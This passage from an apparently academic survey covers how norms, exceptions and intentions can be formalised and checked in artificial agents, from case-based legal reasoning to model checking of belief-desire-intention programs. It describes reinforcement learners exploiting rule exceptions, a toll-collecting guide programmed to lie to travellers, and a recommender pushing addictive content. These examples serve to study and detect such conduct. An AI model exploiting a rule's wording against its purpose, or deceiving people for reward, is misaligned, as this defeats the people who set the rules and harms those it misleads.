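This makes the values explicit, and anyone who disagrees with a norm can look up the scores behind it. But the policymaker uses the values only to choose the norms. The output is a list of norms about actions, and a checker applies them using only their wording. If the candidates didn't include a norm about memorials, the chosen set will still keep the truck out.

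### Deriving exceptions from decided cases

Anyone judging a case that nobody foresaw has to reason from the norm's purpose. Researchers in artificial intelligence and law call models of such reasoning teleological, because they explain decisions by the ends those decisions serve. In 1993, Berman and Hafner challenged researchers to represent the values at stake in legal cases, not just the factual similarities between them. *An exercise in formalising teleological case-based reasoning* (2002) responds with a method for comparing conflicting precedents by the values they advance.

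Three old cases about wild animals show how this works. In *Pierson v. Post*, a man was hunting a fox on open land when somebody else killed it. In *Keeble v. Hickeringill*, a professional hunter lured ducks to his pond and the defendant scared them away. In *Young v. Hitchens*, a professional fisherman had spread his nets when the defendant got inside them and took the fish. The duck hunter won, while the fox hunter and the fisherman lost.

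It is hard to see from a list of facts why the duck hunter won and the fisherman lost, since each was earning a living and neither had yet caught the animals. A teleological model attaches a value to each relevant fact, or factor:

- The plaintiff had not caught the animal. This favours the defendant, because a clear rule about ownership prevents disputes.
- The plaintiff was earning a living. This favours the plaintiff, because it protects productive work.
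- The defendant was earning a living. This favours the defendant, also because it protects productive work.

In the fox case, the only factor that applies is that the plaintiff had not caught the animal, so the defendant wins. In the duck case the plaintiff had no catch either, but he was earning a living. Since he won, productive work must outrank clear ownership. In the fish case both sides were earning a living, so productive work supports both, and clear ownership decides the case for the defendant. This ranking of the two values explains all three decisions.

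Another possible explanation is that the court wanted to protect the plaintiff's land, since the ducks were on his own pond. In *A Model of Legal Reasoning with Cases Incorporating Theories and Values*, Bench-Capon and Sartor therefore treat reasoning with cases as constructing, evaluating and applying a theory. In *Theory Based Explanation of Case Law Domains*, they include a systematic link between factors and values in such theories. Chorley and Bench-Capon describe a tool that turns such a theory into a program in *An empirical investigation of reasoning with legal cases through theory construction*.

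Suppose a park warden once let in an ambulance for a jogger. Admitting it served safety and excluding it would have served quiet, so the decision ranks safety above quiet. If a kiosk in the park catches fire, this ranking yields an exception for the fire engine, even though nobody has written one. The vehicles' different colours are irrelevant because colour serves neither value. If the firefighters were only coming for lunch, that difference would be relevant, because admitting them would not serve safety. Bench-Capon (2001) makes roughly this point in *Truth and Consequence*, arguing that considering social purposes gives precedents more predictive power.

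Similar reasoning applies to the truck. Being a vehicle is normally a factor in favor of exclusion because vehicles endanger people and make noise. A truck on a pedestal does neither, so excluding it for being a vehicle would serve no value.

The defeasible rules Neufeld uses also allow exceptions, but someone has to write and rank them first. A teleological theory can produce new ones, though it still depends on someone's judgment about which value each factor serves, and the duck case shows that reasonable people could choose differently.

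### Norm avoidance

Exceptions also give an agent opportunities to evade a norm without violating it, which Alcaraz (2026) calls norm avoidance in the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*. During the Covid lockdowns, for example, some people adopted dogs partly because dog owners were allowed out for walks. In a version of Pac-Man, the player must not eat ghosts, except that it may eat an orange ghost beside it to protect itself. Eating ghosts earns points, so a learning agent has an incentive to seek out orange ghosts and eat them under the exception.

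*Learning from Learning Machines* (LaCroix and Bengio, 2020) gives a general reason to expect such behaviour. An agent that maximises something under explicit constraints tends to end up at the edge of what they allow. In linear optimisation problems with a bounded optimum, some best solution always lies at a corner of the permitted region, though this is not true of every kind of problem. In the paper's thought experiment, a profit-maximising company that could earn more without a certain law is already acting at the limit of what that law allows. This is harmless if the limit is in the right place, just as a driver at exactly the speed limit is doing nothing wrong. But an optimiser also has an incentive to find actions that a rule's wording permits and its purpose does not.

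Alcaraz's definition applies to a single step, in which an agent in one state performs an action and reaches another state. A norm is "defeated" when an exception to it applies. The step is norm avoidant if the agent does what the norm would otherwise forbid, the norm is defeated, and the agent has no excuse. There are two possible excuses:

- Something other than the agent defeated the norm, and no path that complies with the norm leads to the agent's goal.
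- The norm was defeated on a fully compliant path to one of the agent's goals, and no other compliant path would have left the norm in force.

As printed, the definition requires both conditions to hold. The explanation that follows it and the test cases treat either one as enough.

To apply the definition, the agent needs to keep track of more than violations. For each step and each norm, *C* is −1 if the agent does not comply and 0 if it does, and *D* is −1 if the norm is defeated and 0 if it is not. The score for violations is then

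```
V = min(0, C − D)
```

Non-compliance with a norm in force gives *V* = −1. Non-compliance with a defeated norm gives *V* = 0, so an agent that only tries to avoid violations incurs no penalty for triggering exceptions. Alcaraz therefore has the agent also learn how likely each action is to lead to defeat and non-compliance. The agent is responsible for a norm's defeat if another available action would have made the defeat less likely. The agent keeps a record of this responsibility for later situations in which it could benefit from the exception.

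There are three strategies for choosing actions. Each ranks several criteria in order, so a later criterion only breaks ties between actions that are equally good on the earlier ones.

- Lex minimises violations, then non-compliance with norms whose defeat the agent is responsible for, and then maximises reward.
- Lex-C has the same first two criteria. Before it considers reward, it also tries to reach as many goals as possible and then to minimise all non-compliance, including with norms that something else defeated.
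- Lex-O uses the order of Lex-C but forgives some non-compliance. It does so if the agent defeated the norm while taking the best path to a goal that it expected to reach without violations and without exploiting the exception.

Alcaraz compared agents using these strategies with one that only maximises reward, in six small environments where the outcome of every action is certain. The table shows which behaviour counts as correct in each environment and which agents behaved that way.

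| Situation | Correct behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car may use the pavement only if the road is blocked. It is, and there is no detour. | Use the pavement | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The same, but there is a detour. | Take the detour | no | no | yes | yes |
| An energy user may buy from the national grid only if it took less than the optimal amount from a shared pool. | Take the optimal amount and do not buy | no | yes | yes | yes |
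| The same, but taking less also lets it share energy with neighbours. | Share, then buy | no | no | no | yes |
| A tram may exceed the speed limit only if it is late. | Leave on time | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The same, but waiting at a busy stop serves more passengers. | Wait, obey the limit, shorten the next stop | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Total correct | | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

In the ordinary tram case, the reward-only agent waits for extra passengers until it is late and then speeds. Lex leaves on time, because it would be responsible for the delay if it waited. But when the road is blocked, Lex drives on the pavement even if there is a detour, because it did not cause the blockage and so has no reason to prefer the slower route.

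The energy user that shares with its neighbours is the most debatable case. Under Lex and Lex-C, the agent shares the energy but then refuses to buy more, even though sharing was a goal in its own right. Alcaraz thinks the agent should buy more, but suggests that anyone who disagrees use Lex-C. If the agent should not buy more, Lex-C would get all six cases right and Lex-O only five.

Lex-O's perfect score shows mainly that it implements the definition, because the six environments cover combinations of the factors that the definition itself uses: who defeated the norm, whether a compliant alternative exists, and whether the agent has a second goal. Alcaraz acknowledges that the strategies also do not cover two agents that cooperate by defeating each other's norms.

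These formulas represent only how an exception came to apply, not the norm's purpose. That is enough to detect the misuse in the tram case. However, the loud drone in the park and Jon's misleading but true remark to the traveller both comply with the wording of the norms without needing an exception, so a method that checks for misuse of exceptions will not flag either.

### Who decides the purpose

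To find fault with Jon or the drone, a checker needs a statement of the norm's purpose, and there may be no agreed purpose to state. As Struchiner and colleagues note, legislators who disagree about outcomes often still vote for the same text. A norm can also have several purposes, so someone who chooses the purpose after seeing the case can justify almost any verdict. In Fuller's example, the citizens who oppose the memorial find it an eyesore. If the rule also protects the look of the park, the truck has to stay out after all, whereas a rule only about clean air would let an electric car drive through.

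Schauer adds that a society may accept the bad results a rule's wording sometimes produces in order to deny judges, bureaucrats and police officers the power to rewrite rules to suit what they think best, perhaps mistakenly. Courts sometimes accept such results too. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill*, the US Supreme Court followed the plain meaning of the Endangered Species Act and protected the habitat of a three-inch fish, though the majority conceded that this sacrificed a great public benefit and millions of dollars. Clear wording also helps people who disagree about morality to know what to expect of each other, so a family that arrives with a picnic in its pickup truck can read the sign and turn around.

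Tamanaha (2008), in *Revisting Hart v. Fuller*, sees a strong consensus among legal theorists on Hart's side. But Hart later conceded that a legal system could use purpose, rather than the meaning of words, to separate a rule's clear cases from its doubtful ones. On Schauer's reading, the remaining disagreement is whether law must work this way, as Fuller believed, or merely can.

Those who favour purposive interpretation reply by distinguishing a norm's purpose from what its legislators had in mind. Schauer explains that for Fuller, the purpose is closer to what a reasonable person would see a reasonable law as serving. A law can then have a purpose even if legislators disagree about it. A judge who must follow that purpose also has less freedom, at least in theory, than a judge in Hart's penumbra, who has discretion to decide much as a legislator would.

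They can also point to cases where the wording alone gives a result that few people would defend. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a New York court had to decide whether a man who had killed his grandfather could inherit under the grandfather's will. The majority and the dissent agreed that the plain meaning of the statute gave him the property, but the majority refused to let him have it. (American courts have not been consistent about this. Schauer mentions numerous decisions that let people inherit who were in some way responsible for the death.)

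A formal checker can partly address the worry about arbitrary verdicts, because its users can fix the list of purposes before any case arises. Fuller's remark about the noisy car suggests testing the act against each plausible purpose and giving a verdict only if the results agree. The car fails on both safety and quiet, so nobody has to settle which one the rule is for. The truck passes on both but fails on the look of the park. If the park's look is on the list, the checker should report the disagreement and leave the decision to whoever has authority over the park.

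## Agents whose intentions are written in their program

A belief-desire-intention agent is a program that explicitly stores its beliefs, its goals and its intentions, which are the plans it has adopted, in memory and reasons over them to choose its acts. If Ruth and Karl were programs of this kind, a checker could look up what they believed and wanted.

The design goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in 1987 that an intention is a commitment to a plan. Most philosophers had treated intentions as combinations of beliefs and desires. Suppose Lena has a bad tooth. She wants a filling but also wants to spend Thursday afternoon at the lake. She can have both desires without acting on either. Once she intends to see the dentist that afternoon, she has to work out the details her plan leaves open, such as how to get there. She turns down options that conflict with the plan,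 including the lake. She also keeps track of whether the plan is working, so if the bus doesn't come, she takes a taxi.

Lena also expects the filling to hurt, but she does not look for ways to make it hurt, refuse an anaesthetic because it would prevent the pain, or ask for more drilling if she feels nothing. On Bratman's account, she intends the filling and merely foresees the pain. Bob's attitude to Alice's car is similar, since he would not go back with more matches if the car survived.

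### Persistent goals and the dental patient

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, turned much of Bratman's account into logic. They define intention through the concept of a persistent goal. An agent has p as a persistent goal if three conditions hold:

1. The agent believes that p is not yet true.
2. The agent has the goal that p will be true later.
3. The agent will keep this goal at least until it believes that p is true or that p can never be true.

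In a weaker version, the agent may also drop the goal when it stops believing some other condition, such as its reason for adopting the goal. If Lena's commitment depends on her having a cavity, she can cancel the appointment when an X-ray shows she doesn't have one.

The difficulty is to keep the pain out of Lena's intentions. In this logic a possible world is a single line of events, past and future. Lena's goals are whatever holds in all of the worlds she has chosen, and she may choose only from worlds she believes possible. If she is certain that fillings hurt, every such world with a filling also has pain in it, so pain becomes one of her goals. (So does tomorrow's sunrise, since she believes that it is inevitable.)

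Cohen and Levesque rely on the third condition to stop this goal from becoming an intention. Suppose that in the waiting room Lena hears about a new anaesthetic. She now thinks a painless filling is possible, so she drops the goal of pain, although she hasn't felt any pain and doesn't think pain is impossible. The goal was therefore not persistent, and she never intended the pain.

This definition works only if Lena stops believing the side effect will occur. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, object that an agent who always believes the side effect will occur still counts as intending it. Two patients could have the same thoughts now, but only the one who never hears about the anaesthetic would count as intending to suffer. A checker using this definition would need to know an agent's future beliefs to judge its present intention.

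In Rao and Georgeff's own logic, a possible world is a tree with one past and many possible futures, whose branches include the choices open to the agent. The agent has one set of worlds for its beliefs, one for its goals and one for its intentions, and it intends whatever is true in all of its intention worlds. Each world that Lena believes possible must contain a goal world, which is the same tree with some branches cut off, and each goal world must contain an intention world. This ensures that Lena intends only things she believes she could achieve.

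The reverse does not have to hold. Lena may also have goal and intention worlds that are not part of any world she believes possible, and in one of these the filling is painless. She then doesn't intend the pain, because it doesn't occur in all of her intention worlds, even if she firmly believes it will come.

The drawback is that Lena's intentions now involve a world she considers impossible, and the logic has no rule for when to include such a world. Rao and Georgeff prove that someone can intend the filling, be certain of the pain and not intend the pain without contradiction, but they do not prove that Lena is such a person. Likewise, the logic allows a modeller to give Bob an intention world in which the insurer pays and the car survives, which makes the loss of the car unintended. It also allows a modeller to leave that world out, which can make the loss intended.

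Some unwanted intentions also remain. The agent intends every logical truth and everything that follows logically from its other intentions, so Lena intends "a filling or a bank robbery". In a companion paper, *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) acknowledge that their logic, though it solves the side-effect problems, captures only a weak form of Bratman's asymmetry thesis. Bratman held that it is irrational to intend something while believing you won't do it, but not irrational to intend it without believing you will.

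Rao and Georgeff separately consider how long an agent keeps an intention. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up when it no longer believes success is possible, and an open-minded agent when success is no longer its goal. Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has succeeded. The proof doesn't depend on what the agent does, and they point out that the agent need not even act on its intention. The result follows from one axiom that every intention eventually ends and another that a blindly committed agent's intention ends only when the agent believes it has succeeded.

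### Purposely, knowingly, recklessly

Criminal law distinguishes more states of mind than intending and foreseeing. In much American law, people act purposely if they aim at a result, knowingly if they are practically certain it will follow, and recklessly if they consciously disregard a serious risk of it. Under strict liability, their state of mind makes no difference.

*Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of `Mens Rea'* (Broersen, 2009) formalises several of these categories. It combines operators for knowledge and obligation with "stit", short for "sees to it that", which is the basic operator of a family of logics about agency. Each category corresponds to the conditions for violating a particular type of obligation. At the bridge, Karl knowingly misinforms the traveller. A villager who vouched for the bridge despite having heard a vague rumour about the beams would misinform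 the traveller recklessly. Ruth could violate only a strict obligation.

To define acting purposely, the logic must represent what an agent is trying to do as well as what the agent knows. Bob knows that the fire will destroy Alice's car, and an arsonist who hated Alice would know it too. Knowledge alone therefore does not distinguish them. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2022), in *A Stit Logic of Responsibility*, add operators for belief and intention and use the larger logic to characterise several modes of responsibility.

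### How to check a program's plans

A logic of intention describes agents in general. To judge a particular agent, someone has to show that its program has the required property. Suppose the village installs a talking guide at the bridge, which adopts the goal fill_box whenever its toll box is empty. It has three plans and uses the first one that applies:

```
P1:  asked, believes rotten, has goal fill_box  ->  say_safe
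P2:  asked, believes rotten                     ->  say_unsafe
P3:  asked, does not believe rotten             ->  say_safe
```

The guide repeats a cycle in which it reads its sensors, updates its beliefs and goals, adopts a plan and carries it out. The village wants it never to say that the bridge is safe while believing that the beams are rotten. With B for what the agent believes, D for what it attempts to do, and G for "at every step", the property is:

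```
G( D(say_safe) → ¬B(rotten) )
```

A model checker then tries every input. In each cycle a traveller may or may not ask, the beams may or may not be rotten, and the box may or may not be empty, which makes eight combinations. If the guide remembers nothing else from one cycle to the next, the search ends after these eight, however long the guide runs. In one of them, a traveller asks, the beams are rotten and the box is empty, and the guide adopts P1 and says that the bridge is safe. This violates the property, so the checker returns the case as a counterexample. If the village deletes P1 and repeats the search, all eight cases pass, which proves the property for the new program.

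This property covers only half of the traditional definition of lying. Suppose the village adds the other half and forbids the guide from saying "safe" when it believes the beams are rotten *and* intends the traveller to think the bridge is safe. The original guide, with P1 still in place, passes this check. It stores a goal about the toll box and a plan to say "safe". The plan gets the traveller to pay by making them falsely believe the bridge is safe, but the programmer included nothing about the traveller's beliefs in the program.

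### Choosing where to crash-land

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, applied model checking to an agent that chooses plans on ethical grounds. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe one of the test cases, an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. Four principles forbid it to harm people, animals, itself or property, in decreasing order of importance. The aircraft prefers plans that violate fewer and less important principles.

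| Possible landing site | Principle violated |
|---|---|
| Empty field | none |
| Empty public road | do not damage property |
| Field with overhead power lines | do not damage property |
| Field with people in it | do not harm people |

The model checker covered every combination of available sites. Dennis and colleagues proved, for instance, that the aircraft lands on the road only if no empty field is available. Landing on the road and landing on the power lines violate the same principle, and the policy does not rank one above the other.

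The proof assumes that the second column of the table is correct. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) explain in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* that the agent relies on an external source to identify which principles each action would violate. If that source wrongly classifies a field full of campers as empty, the aircraft will land there and still satisfy the property. The principles also do not distinguish harm intended as a means from harm that is a side effect. Each makes it unethical to cause or allow a certain harm, so landing in order to hit the campers counts the same as hitting them while trying to stop safely.

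Dennis and Fisher describe a similar check of a robot that tries to keep a person away from danger and follows Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law protects humans, the second requires obedience and the third protects the robot. The checker examined only the component that chooses between two or three proposed tasks. Under a given law, either task in a pair could be better or the two could be equal, so three tasks give 27 combinations for the first law alone. The proof established that the robot chose a task that violated the third law only if every alternative violated the first or second, but it did not establish that Asimov's ranking of the laws was a good one.

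An agent can also work out from written rules whether its plans comply. *APIA* (Meyer and Inclezan, 2021) describes an architecture in which the agent's memory records its current goal, the plan it has adopted and how far it has got. Rules specify which actions are permitted and which are obligatory. A plan complies strongly with the permissions if the rules permit every action in it, and weakly if they forbid none of its actions but leave some neither permitted nor forbidden. The agent's controller sets the minimum level of compliance, and the agent looks for plans that meet it. Past actions always count as compliant, so an agent that once had no compliant option can still make compliant plans afterwards. This makes sense for planning, but anyone judging the agent's past actions would need a different definition of compliance.

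### A home that changes its values at night

Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021), deal with agents whose values depend on the situation. In their example, a smart home can turn on the lights, switch on a games console or evacuate the residents. Being able to see is normally worth 10 points, but at night it is worth nothing. Each context has a condition, such as "it is night", and a list of changes to a default set of values, goals and facts. In every cycle the home does the following:

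1. It reads its sensors and updates its beliefs.
2. It finds the contexts whose conditions hold and applies their changes to the defaults. If two contexts can hold together, they must not assign different values to the same thing.
3. An ethical reasoner lists the permissible actions.
4. The home chooses one of these and attempts it, or does nothing if the list is empty.

The reasoner can use different ethical theories. Dennis and colleagues tested a utilitarian version, which adds up the points, and a Kantian version, which first rules out actions that use a person merely as a means and then chooses by points. The model checker went through every possible sequence of contexts and proved the same property for both versions:

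```
G( B(fire) → eventually D(evacuate) )
```

The property is that if the home believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts an evacuation. A home with a broken smoke detector satisfies this because it never believes there is a fire. A home that waits an hour before attempting an evacuation also satisfies it, since the property sets no deadline. A home whose residents can't get out satisfies it too, since the property requires only an attempt.

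The Kantian version depends on the goals of each action. Users found it hard to state these for every action, so the program infers them. An outcome counts as a goal of an action if the action causes it and it is one of the home's general goals. This rule can attribute goals that the agent didn't have in mind when acting. If Bob had long wanted to be rid of Alice's car, the rule would count its destruction as one of his goals in setting the fire, even if he was thinking only of the insurance that night.

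Dennis and Fisher later described a version of the home that would not evacuate people in the dark. It used the principle of double effect, which forbids using harm as a means. Its designers had given the lights a value of −1 because they use electricity, and people's safety a value of 10. At night people can't see their way out without the lights, so turning them on counted as a harm used as a means to safety, and the home ruled it out.

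The designers could not at first agree on how to fix this. They now lean towards treating electricity use as a further consequence of the lights being on, not as a step towards safety. Dennis and Fisher use the case to argue that a system still needs verification after its users have approved its values. Each line of this model looked reasonable, and many people would have approved it.

### Deriving the property from ranked rules

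The village could simply write down the property it wanted from its guide, but that is harder when an agent's moral rules conflict, because no agent can satisfy them all. Mermet, in *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, written with Gaële Simon, derives a property that an agent can satisfy from the rules and a ranking of them. Each moral rule limits the values that a variable may take in certain circumstances. With two rules, the method produces three requirements:

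- Whenever the higher-ranked rule applies, the agent follows it.
- When only the lower-ranked rule applies, the agent follows that one.
- When both apply and some value satisfies both, the agent chooses such a value.

In one example, agent C has to give A and B a reason for turning down a meeting. C could say that C has a date with A's wife or that A is bad at organising meetings, either of which would hurt A. C could also say that C crashed a car borrowed from B, which would hurt B, or that C is ill. C must not hurt anyone and must not lie, and the rule against hurting people ranks higher.

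| True reason | What C may tell A | What C may tell B |
|---|---|---|
| Date with A's wife | illness or the crash | the date |
| Illness | illness | illness |
| A's bad organising | illness or the crash | A's bad organising |
| The crash | the crash | anything except the crash |

Mermet works out the column for A, and the same formulas give the column for B. If C has a date with A's wife, C must tell B, because the news doesn't hurt B and honesty then requires it. Few people would want this, but it follows because the rules count only hurt to the listener. Similarly, the rules define a lie as an answer that differs from the true reason stored in C's program, so the check doesn't depend on what C wants A to believe.

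Mermet would use a theorem prover to show that an agent satisfies such requirements. A prover reasons about the program's formulas instead of searching through its states, of which a large system can have a huge number. But a prover for first-order logic can fail to find a proof of something true, so failure does not show that the agent violates the rules. The paper derives the requirements for C and for a traffic light at a crossroads, but doesn't report a proof that any particular agent meets them.

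### Five rescue agents with conflicting duties

In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) used a simulation to study conflicting obligations. A user assigns a rescue vehicle one of five victims on a map with hazardous areas that the vehicle is not supposed to enter. On the way, the vehicle may come across other victims, and stopping for them can make it miss the assigned victim's deadline.

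Five types of agent ran on the same 1,000 random maps. All were task planners, which keep an ordered list of steps and may revise it as they go. The last column of the table shows how often each type completed the assigned rescue when hazards did not slow it down.

| Agent | May stop for others | Avoids hazards | Protects the assigned rescue | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | no | no | no | 100% |
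| Utilitarian | yes | no | no | 63.3% |
| Deontic | no | yes | no | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | yes | yes | no | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | yes | yes | yes | 81.1% |

The dutiful agent stops for another victim only if it can still reach the assigned one in time. This resembles Bratman's idea that an intention rules out options that conflict with it. The dutiful agent still rescued more victims per map on average (1.54) than the utilitarian-deontic agent (1.36), which would abandon the assigned victim for a nearer one. When entering a hazard also took extra time, the amoral agent's direct route was often slower, so its completion rate fell to 72.6%, below the deontic agent's 81.3%.

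The three agents that avoid hazards did not enter one in any run. This is strong evidence but not proof. If an agent commits no violations on 1,000 random maps, one can be 95% confident that its violation rate on maps of the same kind is below about 0.3%. A model checker could rule out violations entirely by covering every possible map, but only if the maps are small enough to search.

### What the stored intention guarantees

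If a belief-desire-intention agent passes a model check, its stored intention drives its choice of plan in the model, and that choice has the stated property for every input the model allows. The intention drives the choice because of how the program runs. The interpreter, the software that runs it, selects a plan using the stored beliefs and goals, records that plan as the current intention and carries out its steps. When the guide says "safe" under P1, we know which plan produced the statement, because the guide can speak only by carrying out a plan.

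The guarantee does not cover what the stored words mean. If a programmer renamed fill_box to help_travellers, the guide would behave exactly as before, but a check for selfish goals would no longer find one. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues leave open whether intentions in a program are genuine intentions or merely serve a similar function. The proofs do not depend on the answer, because they concern only the stored entries and the acts that follow.

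A model checker can evaluate the smart home's formula, which begins with B(fire), because the home has a list of beliefs in which "fire" either appears or doesn't. A neural network trained on examples usually has no such list. Whatever corresponds to a belief or a plan is spread over many numbers, and nobody has specified which of them to read. A language model can write out a plan before it acts, but nothing in its construction guarantees that it will follow the plan or act for the reasons it wrote down.

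Dennis and Fisher accept that current methods may be unable to formally verify purely learned ethical behaviour, which would then have to be tested instead. They are more hopeful about hybrid systems, which learn a ranking of values or a set of rules and store it explicitly. Such a system could recheck its rules whenever they change and alert someone if a user's preferences conflict with standard ethics. If a system stores no intentions, a checker needs a definition of intention that does not refer to stored ones, such as one based on what the system would have done if its act had not produced the outcome.

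## Defining intention by what the agent would otherwise have done

One way to find out why people do something is to ask whether they would still do it if the result were certain anyway. A gardener who waters her plants to make them grow would stop if they were sure to grow without her. Ward and colleagues use this idea to define intention without referring to stored goals or plans. In their first, informal version, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other act would be just as good for the agent if it too were certain to lead to that outcome.

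To apply this to Bob, suppose the insurance payment is worth 100 to him and the trouble and risk of lighting the fire subtract 5. Lighting it is then worth 95, and leaving the matches in the drawer is worth 0.

- If the insurer were going to pay anyway, leaving the matches in the drawer would be worth 100. Bob would have no reason to light the fire, so he intends the payment.
- If the garage were going to burn down anyway, the insurer would pay for it, and Bob would again get 100 without striking a match. So he also intends the burning of the garage, as a means.
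- If something else were going to destroy Alice's car, leaving the matches in the drawer would still be worth 0, and Bob would still light the fire. He does not intend the loss of the car.

The test also works on the village's talking guide, which has no stored goal about what travellers believe. If the traveller were going to think the bridge safe anyway, the guide could stay silent and still collect the toll, so it intends the false belief. The frightened witness does not intend the jury to believe the false story. Even if the jury were sure to believe it anyway, the witness would still have to tell it, because the defendant's associates are listening.

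*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) cites a similar test from the legal theorist R.A. Duff, under which agents intend an effect if they would regard their act as a failure without it. By this test, Bob intended to get the payment but not to destroy the car, because he would have regarded the fire as a failure without the payment but not if the car had survived. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that legal intent was never simply a description of inner mental states, since courts routinely infer or impute it. Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of intention, and *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) mentions that a standard textbook on multi-agent systems calls the attempt to formalize it "the road to hell".

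### Beliefs, utilities and the reference set

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner worked the idea out in detail six years before Ward and colleagues. They start from what they call the agent's epistemic state, which has three parts:

- *K* is a set of causal settings. Each is a causal model with particular values for its exogenous variables. Bob might consider one setting in which Alice's car is next to the garage and another in which she has driven to work.
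- Pr gives each setting a probability, according to what the agent believes before acting.
- **u** gives a utility to each world, meaning each complete list of values for the endogenous variables.

An act's expected utility, EU, is its average utility over the settings, with each setting weighted by its probability. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that agents choose the act with the highest expected utility.

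An agent intended an *act* if it performed the act, had at least one alternative, and expected none of the alternatives to be better. Someone who has an epileptic seizure has no alternative and so does not intend it. The definition also handles a puzzle from Roderick Chisholm. A nephew is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. Thinking about the plan agitates him so much that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. As far as he knew, the pedestrian was almost certainly a stranger, and the nephew would have preferred not to hit anyone. So he did not intend to run over the pedestrian, or to kill his uncle by doing so.

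Intending an *outcome* is more complicated. Call the act *a*. The reference set REF(*a*) contains the alternative acts with which we compare it. It often contains only doing nothing, or whatever people expected the agent to do, and the verdict can depend on what a modeller puts in it. (Some philosophers think that intention itself works like this. *Contrastive Intentions* argues that an intention relates an agent to an act and an alternative, so that one always intends to do one thing rather than another.)

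The agent intends to affect a set of variables *O* by doing *a* if some set *O′* contains all of *O* and meets two conditions:

```
(a)  EU(a) ≤ the highest EU(a′) for any a′ in REF(a),
     with O′ held at the values a would give it

(b)  no smaller set taken from O′ also meets condition (a)
```

Condition (a) is the question about Bob and the matches. We let the agent do something other than *a*, but give the variables in *O′* the values they would have had under *a*, and check whether the agent still has a reason to prefer *a*.

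Condition (b) excludes side effects. If both the payment and the loss of the car were certain, Bob would have no reason to light the fire, so the pair meets condition (a). But the payment alone meets condition (a), so the pair is larger than necessary, and Bob does not intend the loss of the car.

An agent can intend to affect something without intending the particular result. Suppose a doctor removes part of a patient's lung because nothing else can cure the cancer, and the patient dies in the operation. The doctor intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore define intending to *bring about* a value of a variable by adding two requirements. The agent must consider that value a possible result of the act, and no other possible value may have a higher expected utility. The cure meets both requirements, but the death fails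 the second because the patient's survival has a higher expected utility.

They acknowledge that "intends" is an odd word for unlikely outcomes. Someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win five million dollars, but few people would say the buyer intends to.

### Louis's bomb

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example shows why *O′* may need to be larger than *O*. Louis plants a bomb under a table where his cousin Rufus, who is ahead of him in line for an inheritance, is about to have lunch with Sibella. To Louis, Rufus's death is worth 100, Sibella's is worth 0, and going to jail is worth −200. The paper doesn't specify the chance of jail, so suppose it is 0.1 if he plants the bomb and 0 if he doesn't. Suppose also that the bomb is certain to kill both Rufus and Sibella. Planting it is then worth 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 80.

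In a second version, Louis wants both of them dead, and each death is worth 50. Planting the bomb is again worth 80. The table shows what abstaining would be worth in each version if we hold one or both deaths fixed.

| What Louis does | Only Rufus's death has value | Each death is worth 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plants the bomb | 80 | 80 |
| Abstains | 0 | 0 |
| Abstains, but Rufus dies anyway | 100 | 50 |
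| Abstains, but Sibella dies anyway | 0 | 50 |
| Abstains, but both die anyway | 100 | 100 |

In the first version, Rufus's death alone brings the value of abstaining above 80, so Louis intends it. Sibella's death alone does not, and Rufus's death is enough without it. So Louis does not intend to kill Sibella, even though he knows the bomb will kill her.

In the second version, a test that fixed only one outcome at a time would absurdly imply that Louis intends neither death. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and if Sibella were going to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. But fixing both deaths makes abstaining worth 100, so the smallest sufficient set contains both, and Louis intends to kill both of them.

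Planting the bomb is worth 100 − 200*p* in both versions, where *p* is the chance of jail, so these verdicts hold for any *p* below 0.5, not just 0.1. Above 0.5, Louis would do better to stay at home.

### A viewer who falls asleep

Ward and colleagues found two faults in the definition of intending to bring about an outcome. Under this definition, an agent can intend an outcome that it believes it cannot influence, and it can fail to intend the outcome it acted to bring about. Both faults arise because the definition requires the intended value to be the best possible one.

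One example is an algorithm that recommends videos. The user likes either comedy or drama, and the algorithm knows which. It can show comedy, drama or addictive content, and the user watches anything that is addictive or matches their taste. The algorithm gets utility when the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app still running, which gives the algorithm very high utility, but the algorithm cannot cause this.

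Suppose, using invented numbers, that the user falls asleep on 20% of evenings. Each of those evenings is worth 8 to the algorithm, while an ordinary evening's viewing is worth 1. We compare showing addictive content with always showing the wrong genre, which the user won't watch while awake.

| What the algorithm does | User awake (80%) | User asleep (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows addictive content | 1 | 8 | 2.4 |
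| Shows the wrong genre | 0 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Shows the wrong genre, but an awake user watches anyway | 1 | 8 | 2.4 |

Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the algorithm intends to affect how much the user watches. The best possible amount is a whole night with the app running, so the algorithm intends to bring about only that amount. But the user would have slept through the night whatever the algorithm showed. Addictive content produces only ordinary viewing, which the definition does not count as intended.

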